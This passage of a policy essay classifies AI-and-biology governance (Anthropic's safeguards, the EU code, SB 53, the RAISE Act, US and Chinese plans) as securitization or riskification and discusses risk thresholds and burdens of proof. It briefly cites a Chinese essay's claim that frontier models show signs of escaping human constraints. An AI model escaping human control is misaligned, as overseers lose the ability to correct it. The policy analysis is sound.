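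Anthropic's commitment on novel weapons is weaker. If a model crosses that threshold, the company will apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider range of uses, and will advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the likeliest threats. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including security good enough to make theft of the weights unlikely even by well-resourced attackers, but doesn't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Company practice is therefore riskified for the danger that developers understand best, but mixes precaution with competitive calculation for the more extreme one.

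The actors are the weakest part of the arrangement, because riskification normally gives lasting duties to several organisations that can check one another, and here a single company holds nearly all of them. Public reporting helps somewhat. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed that the company had gone eleven months without running its biological filters on conversations with the contractors who rate its models. American virology had no comparable reporting, and a laboratory could have kept such a mistake quiet.

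Outsiders still depend on the company to find and report its own lapses. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent specialists who get much the same access as employees. But its policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing either biological threshold wouldn't trigger a review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one.

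## Laws and government action on AI and biology

Since the summer of 2025, the European Union, California and New York have turned parts of companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties, so outsiders depend a little less on a company's goodwill to learn how it handles biological danger. The US and Chinese governments have also published plans. Discourse, actors and tools are useful for classifying these measures too, and actors and tools again deserve more weight than discourse.

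### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". Under the legal definition, quoted by the medical-device consultancy Emergo by UL, the risk must come from a model's most advanced abilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An outbreak that killed a few thousand people could fit this definition even if no official claimed that a state might collapse. According to GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, the extra duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and to others that the EU's AI Office designates.

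The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how a provider can assess and reduce such risks. Independent experts spent nine months drafting its safety chapter, and their chairs describe it on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for meeting binding obligations. Meta declined to sign, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law in some other way.

Signatories must always assess four dangers, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first category covers accidents as well as attacks, and the *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which the evaluation group METR hosts, repeats this wording. The category also covers lower barriers for attackers and greater damage from an attack. Signatories therefore can't follow the American advisory board on virology, which concentrated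 on accidents and neglected misuse.

CSET explains that the provider estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process until it is. This resembles quantified risk assessment, but the code accepts estimates in words as well as in numbers. It also calls for a safety margin for uncertainty about the tests and the safeguards. Providers will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. Uncertainty therefore leads to stricter precautions, much as it did when Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025.

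This measure comes closer to Corry's account of riskification than any other public measure on AI and biology. The discourse also fits, since a European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, put help with biological weapons in the same sentence as risks to fundamental rights and named no enemy. The weak point is that each provider still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must send them to the AI Office, which can object.

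The duties began in August 2025, and the grace period on enforcement ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers came from ordinary lawmaking, although compelled testing and recalls might look like exceptional measures. Legislators debated the law for about three years, and companies can challenge the fines in court.

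### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, sets a casualty threshold for catastrophic risk far below anything that could threaten the survival of a state. Legislators named biological attacks among the dangers that concerned them, along with hacking and loss of control. They defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. For biology, the incident must involve expert-level help from the model with making or releasing a weapon.

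An exception in the definition brings the idea of uplift into law. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public can already get, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which leaves some room for arguments about what competitors' models can do.

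SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. If they change it materially, they must publish a justification within 30 days. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

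SB 53 sets no capability threshold or safety margin. A developer that finds its model dangerous can still release it if its own framework allows this and it honestly reports the danger. The findings at the start of the law call for policy that balances "the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks", and this kind of balancing is typical of ordinary politics. The reporting duties are a form of risk management, so the law falls somewhere between ordinary politics and risk management.

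California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and only officials with a specific need may see companies' summaries of risks from models they use internally. The reasons for this secrecy include protecting trade secrets as well as public safety, and nobody had to declare an emergency to justify it. Secrecy in a routine reporting law is therefore weak evidence of securitization, though it can still prevent the public from judging whether the law works.

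SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incidents, and the state's technology department must advise whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill and ended up close to California's law. The original bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. After technology companies lobbied hard for changes, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if lawmakers amended it, according to the New York Law Journal (2025).

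Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* compares it with the Californian law, whose definition of catastrophic risk the act follows. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, deals largely with transparency and reporting. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes an important addition, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. As a permanent regulator, the office could later require more than disclosure, which would move New York closer to the European approach. The law doesn't bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

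This kind of bargaining is typical of ordinary politics, and so is the dispute over who should regulate. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An order can't repeal a state law, but a successful court challenge or an act of Congress could remove the main American rules requiring developers to disclose how they handle biological risk.

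### The federal plan and DNA orders

The White House set out its approach in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The full title begins with "Winning the Race", and much of the plan is about staying ahead of China. The biosecurity section, which is calmer in tone, warns that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens and proposes several layers of screening.

The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check both sequences and customers. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on suppliers' own assurances, and would help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would work with security agencies to evaluate AI models for national security risks, including biological ones.

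Although the plan is about winning a contest, these are tools of risk management, and it doesn't ask for emergency powers. The actors are more mixed, because security agencies help decide what the tests should look for. The plan isn't binding until agencies or Congress act on it.

Federal agencies have been slow to act on screening DNA orders. In 2024, following its 2023 executive order on AI, the Biden administration issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen. Trump's May 2025 order on virology gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Because the requirement is a condition on research grants, it doesn't affect someone who buys DNA with private money. Requiring every American supplier to screen would need a firmer legal basis, most likely a new law.

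Other governments have gaps as well. Britain published screening guidance in 2024, but it is voluntary for suppliers. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Rules on DNA screening have moved more slowly than disclosure rules for AI developers. Threat language about bioterrorism has been common throughout this period but hasn't been enough to get screening rules finished.

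### American steps that look exceptional

The clearest candidates for exceptional measures in 2026 were two US executive branch actions that affected Anthropic. Export controls made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for part of June. The Defense Department also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Zhou Li (2026), in an essay on global AI governance, takes this designation as a sign of deep conflict within the US government over who controls AI.

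The designation followed a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on military uses of its models, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and had nothing to do with biology. The motive for the export controls is harder to establish, but it was more likely concern about cyberattacks than about pathogens, because Anthropic had restricted the first Mythos model in April over its hacking ability.

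Both measures used powers the government already had, but on Floyd's account they can still be exceptional. It is unusual to take an American company's product off the market or to treat a domestic AI developer as a danger to the military's supply chain. Both are weaker cases by the stricter test, and neither is good evidence that anyone has securitized AI-enabled biological misuse.

The June export controls show how quickly the executive can act against a model without new legislation. They weaken the earlier argument that a president would struggle to stop privately funded AI abruptly, at least for models that a company runs on its own computers. If officials believed that a model was helping someone make a pathogen, they could follow this recent example.

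### Survival language and safety standards in China

China combines alarming language with routine instruments. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

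This meets one condition for a securitizing move, since humanity is the referent object and its survival is in question. But the warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. The warning is about loss of control, and the essay doesn't mention biological weapons.

Qing Yuan's proposed remedies are much less dramatic, and none requires a government to break a rule. They include laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems. Industry would have reasonable room to experiment within safety limits that nobody may cross. Countries that distrust one another would start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health monitoring, and work up from there.

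Qing Yuan invokes human survival in the essay but also objects to other countries' securitization of AI. He or she accuses unnamed countries of stretching the idea of security to cover AI as a whole, imposing export controls and dividing the world's supply chains. This is a familiar complaint about the United States, and it serves Chinese interests. It also resembles Wæver's argument that governments use security claims for their own ends.

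The warning's official weight is unclear. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

China's economic planning agency announced its measures on 3 November, almost two weeks before the essay appeared, so the warning about survival can't have been their public justification. *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026), from the news site Phoenix, reports that the agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers and operators will have to manage risks more closely and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and regulatory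 sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision, are meant to reduce the burden. Officials will review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones.

The agency's Wang Ruomeng justified international cooperation by pointing to several AI safety incidents around the world that year, according to Sina Finance (2026). Phoenix gives examples of AI models breaking into other organisations' computers, and the stated concern was again not biology.

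These are still mostly plans. China had no unified national AI law when Caixin (2026) covered the announcement on 4 November. In September, the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years. Its principles include a "risk-oriented" approach, and an appendix explains how to grade risks. China National Radio (2026) reports that the new version puts more emphasis on matching safeguards to the level of risk, with companies' own assessments backed by outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

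The framework isn't binding, but companies still have a reason to follow it. In a state television interview (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Its drafters also make innovation and development the first priority, so the framework combines riskification, in its graded safeguards, with the aims of ordinary politics.

The 2025 version of the Chinese framework listed loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons among the risks of AI. So Chinese officials were treating AI-enabled biological misuse as a subject for risk management more than a year before the *Qiushi* essay raised human survival in another context.

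The original theory of securitization is hard to apply to China. Securitization is easiest to see when a government sets aside a rule that courts or a parliament would otherwise enforce. The Chinese leadership faces few such limits, so it can impose severe measures without asking anyone to accept an exception. The absence of emergency powers in these documents is therefore less reassuring than it would be in European ones.

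### A comparison of policy vocabularies

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compare AI policy more broadly across the EU, the United States and China. They start from the view that all three have securitized AI, though they use "securitized" more loosely than the Copenhagen School did, and ask why similar language has produced such different rules.

Guo and Zhang collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each set of texts, they used a computer program to record which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 words. They then measured how many other terms each term was connected to and how closely it was tied to other well-connected terms, and identified which words appeared near "safety" more often than expected by chance.

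In the European texts, "high risk" had the most connections, and "safety" was most strongly associated with "health". Terms for procedures, such as conformity assessment (a check that a product meets legal requirements), linked the rest of the network. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to be certified. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections, and "safety" was associated with "robustness" and "reliability", which Guo and Zhang interpret as an engineering view of AI. In the Chinese texts, the central term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and it was most closely associated with "stability".

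*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which matters for classifying Chinese policy. The November announcement sounds like product regulation if the term is translated as "safety standards", but like a matter for the state if it is translated as "security standards". A count of threat words in an English translation would therefore partly measure the translator's choices.

The evidence for the American result is weak. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, a word used once will appear in 15 successive windows, so the association seems to come from a single use of "robustness". By the same calculation, "health" occurs at least 65 times in the European texts, so the evidence for the European result is much stronger. The American texts also include Biden's order, which Trump revoked in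 January 2025.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts show what governments intend rather than what they enforce, and that their material covers only three jurisdictions over a short period. They don't test whether any of these jurisdictions securitized AI. Under the original definition of securitization, most of what they describe would count as riskification or ordinary politics.

Their main conclusion is that the three governments use the same words for fundamentally different things, which makes coordination very hard even when everyone is sincere. This may be right about AI in general, but it is less convincing for biology. The European code, the Californian and New York laws and China's 2025 framework all identify much the same danger, an AI system that helps someone make or use a biological weapon. Officials who disagree about what makes a chatbot safe could still agree on this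 danger.

Phoenix reports that the leaders of the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, though China's account of the meeting gives little further detail. The only specific point American officials described was that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

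### Where each measure falls

The table uses the three indicators to classify the main measures as they stood in December 2026.

| Measure | Discourse | Actors | Tools | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk that must become acceptable | Developers, supervised by the AI Office | Repeated assessment, safety margins, recall | Riskified |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk weighed against benefits | Developers, reporting to state offices | Published frameworks, incident reports | Between riskified and ordinary |
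| Biosecurity in the US AI Action Plan | Malicious actors, within a race against rivals | Federal agencies, funded laboratories, DNA suppliers | Screening and model evaluations | Mixed, with mostly riskified tools |
| US export controls and supply-chain designation | National security | The executive | Restrictions on a company and its models | Threat-based, but not shown to concern biology |
| Chinese framework and planned standards | Development and security together, with survival language in *Qiushi* | Central authorities and companies | Graded safeguards, standards, sandboxes | Mixed, with mostly riskified tools |

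None of these governments has securitized AI-enabled biological misuse in the original sense. The measures that mention biology mostly treat it as a category of risk to assess, report or screen for.

A European provider has to satisfy a regulator that can test its model and order a recall. A developer in California mainly has to be truthful about a framework it wrote itself. The US executive branch can restrict a model at short notice under existing national security powers, which have no published threshold for use and no set end date. It could use those powers in response to a biological scare long before the rules on DNA screening are finished.

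## What a risk framing changes

Most rules on AI and biology now rely on tests, thresholds and reports rather than emergency powers. They still involve political decisions about how much danger people should accept, and those decisions can stay in force for decades with little debate.

### Who decides what is acceptable

In American aviation and British nuclear power, regulators set the risk limits that companies must meet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the American limit for catastrophic aircraft failures as one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

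AI has no equivalent, although governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul set out to define the point at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has yet published authoritative thresholds that everyone accepts, so companies use their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several frameworks have changed since then, and a young industry would probably score badly against criteria from older ones.

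A company that never states its risk tolerance still has one, because it has to decide when its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can't object to a figure that isn't written down, and Stelling and colleagues point out that leaving the tolerance unstated also makes it hard for them to examine.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken over the public's decision about whether to accept a risk. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and who held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and society's representatives then decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, but the argument applies at least as well to biology, since the people who would die in an outbreak have no say in a company's risk threshold.

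Starr's division of labour is hard to maintain. He also recommended a limit for nuclear power, of about 100 deaths a year per million people, though others were free to reject it. With AI, even the measurement involves judgement. The researchers who tested Amazon's model had to choose what share of expert-level answers would count as worrying, and an official who received only their verdict would have been relying on that choice.

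Giving the decision to outside specialists would solve only part of the problem. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) warned that the original proposal would "cede control over important matters of public policy to technical standards bodies". Fry (2025) adds in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that anyone who ranks risks has already decided which outcomes are undesirable and whose interests count. A threshold set at pathogens as damaging as COVID-19, for example, reflects a judgment about how much smaller outbreaks matter.

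Specialists know more than legislators about what a model can do and can examine details that would be dangerous to publish. An emergency wouldn't give the public more control either, since it would move the decision to a president or a security agency. But voters can remove a president, unlike a company's chief executive. The best arrangement is probably for a legislature or regulator to set the risk tolerance and for specialists to test whether a model meets it. Europe has partly done this by letting the AI Office object to a company's criteria.

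### Whether to prove danger or safety

When tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Adopting a risk framing doesn't settle this, since Anthropic used one for both Opus 4 and Mythos 5 but resolved its doubts about them in opposite directions.

Safety engineers often require companies to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* explains that a company can then refuse a safety measure only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a filter would cost $30 million a year and prevent $10 million in expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But if the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than ten times the expected harm prevented, the company has to install the filter. Some risk managers also allow a higher ratio for graver dangers,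 which suits a technology with a small chance of causing enormous harm.

This rule puts most of the burden on the company, but it still depends on an estimate of the harm. If the company's analysts put the expected harm at $100,000, the ratio becomes 300 to one and the filter is no longer required. Estimates of the harm from biological misuse can easily differ by that much, so a regulator would have to decide whose estimate counts.

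Another approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and missing evidence or doubt counts against the developer. Ziosi and colleagues question whether the method suits AI. Engineers developed it for mature technologies, and it works less well when the dangers are numerous or hard to define. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a thorough-looking document may give false comfort. Khlaaf and West object that some AI companies use the safety case to set the safety limit, when it should show that a system meets a limit set beforehand.

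Nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker. A regulator who demanded such proof would keep useful medical tools off the market and probably learn very little. It is more reasonable to require the developer to prove something specific, such as that untrained people do no better on an agreed set of tasks with the model than without it, and to set the minimum trial size in advance. A trial too small to find an effect would then count as a failure to show safety.

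### Measures without an end

Because the conditions that make biological misuse possible never go away completely, a filter or screening rule may last indefinitely, with no set date on which anyone has to justify keeping it.

Emergency measures don't reliably end on time either, as the suspended virology projects show. Permanence also has advantages. A DNA company is more likely to invest in good screening if it expects the rule to survive the next election, and a testing agency needs years to train its staff.

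A permanent measure can also become weaker while keeping its name. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments vaguer or less demanding in later versions without clearly justifying the change. Unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

Review dates help with both problems only if someone has said what reviewers should check. A developer could announce that it will relax its filter on certain procedures once every DNA supplier screens its orders, and tighten the filter if tests show that people can get round it. Biologists who lose access would then know what has to change before they get it back.

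### Public debate

The best evidence on how risk management affects public debate comes from climate adaptation. Several researchers have asked whether treating floods, storms and rising seas as risks depoliticizes them, meaning that people start to see them as technical matters and stop arguing about them in public.

A 2023 case study examined Stavanger, a Norwegian coastal city whose economy depends heavily on oil and gas. It drew on 443 pages of official documents and interviews with six city employees and two consultants. In 2007 the city had assigned climate adaptation to its contingency planning department instead of its climate department. The planners commissioned many risk analyses, but the city never adopted a political plan for adaptation. National law already required risk analyses, so nobody had to persuade the city to do them.

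None of the people interviewed described a significant role for politicians or citizens. One set of climate predictions was so complex that city staff couldn't assess it and sent it to another research institute for review. The city also chose to plan for 22 centimetres more sea-level rise than the national guidance recommended. That seemingly technical choice affects what people can build on the waterfront, and a city council could reasonably have debated it.

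Barquet and colleagues then compared Stavanger with Bergen in Norway, Halmstad in Sweden and Dordrecht in the Netherlands. They used 65 documents, 38 interviews and a workshop with 11 people involved in adaptation. All four cities relied on expert assessments, with little public deliberation or sense of urgency. Halmstad was the most extreme case. Its elected representatives showed little interest in the subject, and it depended so much on consultants that software licences limited how far it could update its own climate information. Bergen had built its own expertise and needed consultants less. Barquet and colleagues see some good in this, since the cities at least based their decisions on evidence.

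The Swedish studies make it harder to blame the risk framing. Englund and Barquet reviewed national policy from 2005 to 2022 and found that extreme weather in 2005 had started a shift towards risk language, and that a 2018 strategy presented climate change as a risk that adaptation could control. The government nevertheless continued to use its existing agencies and tools. In *Climate adaptation in multi-level governance systems*, Barquet, Englund and Rhinard (2024) followed Swedish policy from the national to the local level and found some threat language and some risk language, but mostly normal politics with a pronounced role for experts.

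If experts dominate under normal politics, the cause may be the technical subject or the habits of the bureaucracy. None of these studies compares a city that adopted a risk framing with a similar one that didn't. They also aren't independent, because at least three of the four come from the same research project and two cover Stavanger. They show that risk management can coincide with a lack of public debate, but not that risk management is the cause.

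Dependence on experts probably carries over to AI and gets worse. The consultants who advise Halmstad on flooding don't own the river, but an official who can't test an AI model has to rely on the company that built it and wants to sell it. Secrecy carries over too. The four cities made many of their digital maps and data confidential after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and governments have stronger reasons to withhold details about pathogens.

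The rules for AI are new, and people are openly fighting over them, as they did over the EU's and New York's laws. Stavanger had no comparable fight because the laws it needed already existed. But the public argument about AI mostly concerns whether to regulate and who should do it. Far fewer people discuss where to set a biological threshold or how wide the safety margin below it should be. Debate is therefore most likely to fade after a law passes, when companies and regulators start to work out the details.

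*Deciding how to respond* (2025) argues for a deliberative approach to AI policy instead of a purely technical one, because the questions are ambiguous and contested. In biology, without learning anything dangerous, people could debate how many harmless questions a filter may block, which researchers deserve wider access, and how many deaths would make a risk unacceptable. Bergen's experience suggests that public bodies also need their own testers to tell participants whether a company's answers are believable.

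### Too little, too late

Wæver and other critics of securitization worried mainly about governments doing too much, but routine risk management can lead them to do too little. Stavanger's politicians, for example, aimed to cut the city's direct emissions by 80% by 2030, but the action plan accounted for only an 11% cut. Seven of the eight people interviewed doubted that existing policies would be enough. The city had found it easier to prepare for the consequences of climate change than to reduce its own emissions. A government might likewise improve disease monitoring and DNA screening while leaving companies to decide how quickly AI models become better at biology.

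Barquet and colleagues fear that risk management that looks competent makes the public complacent, because people assume some agency is dealing with the problem. They suggest that future researchers ask whether a more existential framing would attract more money and attention.

Disasters often create urgency that was missing before. A landslide in Bergen killed three people in 2005 and eventually led to national mapping of landslide risks. After a flood in 2014, politicians in Halmstad gave more resources to adaptation. Aviation also became safer as people learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues think this way of learning may be inadequate for AI, because some of the harms could be global or irreversible. They also found that most companies scored close to zero on plans for discovering dangers they hadn't already listed.

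A large danger can also go unnoticed when it grows slowly. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, noted earlier, in which each new model can look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing. If each model raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, ten releases multiply the original risk by about 2.6.

A risk framing can still include strict limits, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which nobody needs emergency powers to enforce. Threat language doesn't guarantee action either, as the unfinished rules on DNA orders show. But a risk framing doesn't determine how strict the limit will be, so officials can choose a lenient threshold, underfund its enforcement and still say truthfully that they are managing the risk.

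### Whether talk of risk serves AI companies

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, published a harsher criticism in April 2026. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with tobacco executives. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about dangers that don't exist yet, which makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

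Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, the President of the European Commission repeated the wording of the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril writes that within months the President was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

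This sequence fits the charge but doesn't establish a motive, and executives may have believed what they said. The Act that passed also put extra duties on the most advanced models, which would be surprising if their statements were a diversion. Kayser-Bril is writing about extinction and doesn't discuss biology, where the concern rests partly on trials and tests that outsiders have run.

The charge also fits threat language better than risk language. A company could benefit from a risk framing more quietly. Fry traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought that too many rules were holding industry back. Under this approach, regulators would concentrate on the most serious dangers and leave everyone else alone, which appeals to businesses and to regulators with small budgets.

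Defenders of thresholds can reply that thresholds bind the companies too. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. But $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the level at which most of the law's duties begin. It is also unclear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, and a commitment worded that way is hard to violate. The fines may even encourage companies to word their commitments more vaguely.

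So the reply is right about some thresholds. A threshold binds a company if it requires something burdensome, if outsiders can tell whether the company has complied, and if the company can't rewrite the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's stronger safeguards of 2025 met the first condition and partly met the second, but the company kept the power to change the rule.

Kayser-Bril's concern about present harms also has some merit. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as those to fundamental rights. A model can pass every biology test and still help an employer discriminate. This is a reason to have other rules as well, as the EU does. Fry lists uses that the AI Act bans outright, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, systems that infer people's emotions at work.

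### Which criticisms of emergency politics still apply

Two of the main objections to emergency politics mostly don't apply to governance by evaluations and thresholds. A developer that delays a model, or a regulator that uses an ordinary law to demand tests, doesn't suspend anyone's legal protections. Neither has to name an enemy, so there is less danger of provoking a rival state or turning the public against a group. Barquet and colleagues' claim that riskification is "no less normatively worrisome" than securitization is therefore too sweeping for this kind of governance.

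The objection to secrecy applies almost unchanged under a risk framing. Officials in an emergency and companies with a risk report can both say that publishing the evidence would help attackers. Sometimes they will be right, but either way, giving an independent person access to the full evidence is better than taking their word for it.

Wæver's warning that rulers use security for their own ends needs more adjustment. Company executives, whose interest is commercial, often have the most power over a biological threshold. Wæver's remedy was to return an issue to ordinary politics, but an AI company's threshold is already lawful and ordinary, so critics have to argue for something more specific, such as a public limit on acceptable risk or a regulator that can overrule the company.

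The complaint that emergencies shut down debate also needs a new argument. In an emergency, critics ask for a delay because they have too little time to object. With a threshold, they may have plenty of time, but few of them may be able to follow the tests. The rest need advisers who can follow the tests, because a delay won't help them.

Fry objects that some harms from AI are so uncertain that nobody can calculate their likelihood, and that calling them "risks" suggests more control than anyone has. This objection has no close counterpart in the criticism of emergency framings. A safety margin that doesn't depend on a probability partly answers it, provided the people who set the margin admit that they are guessing its size.

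Opponents of an emergency measure can often point to the rule the government has broken, but someone who thinks a biological threshold is too high has to show that the company chose the wrong level. The company holds most of the evidence needed to show this.
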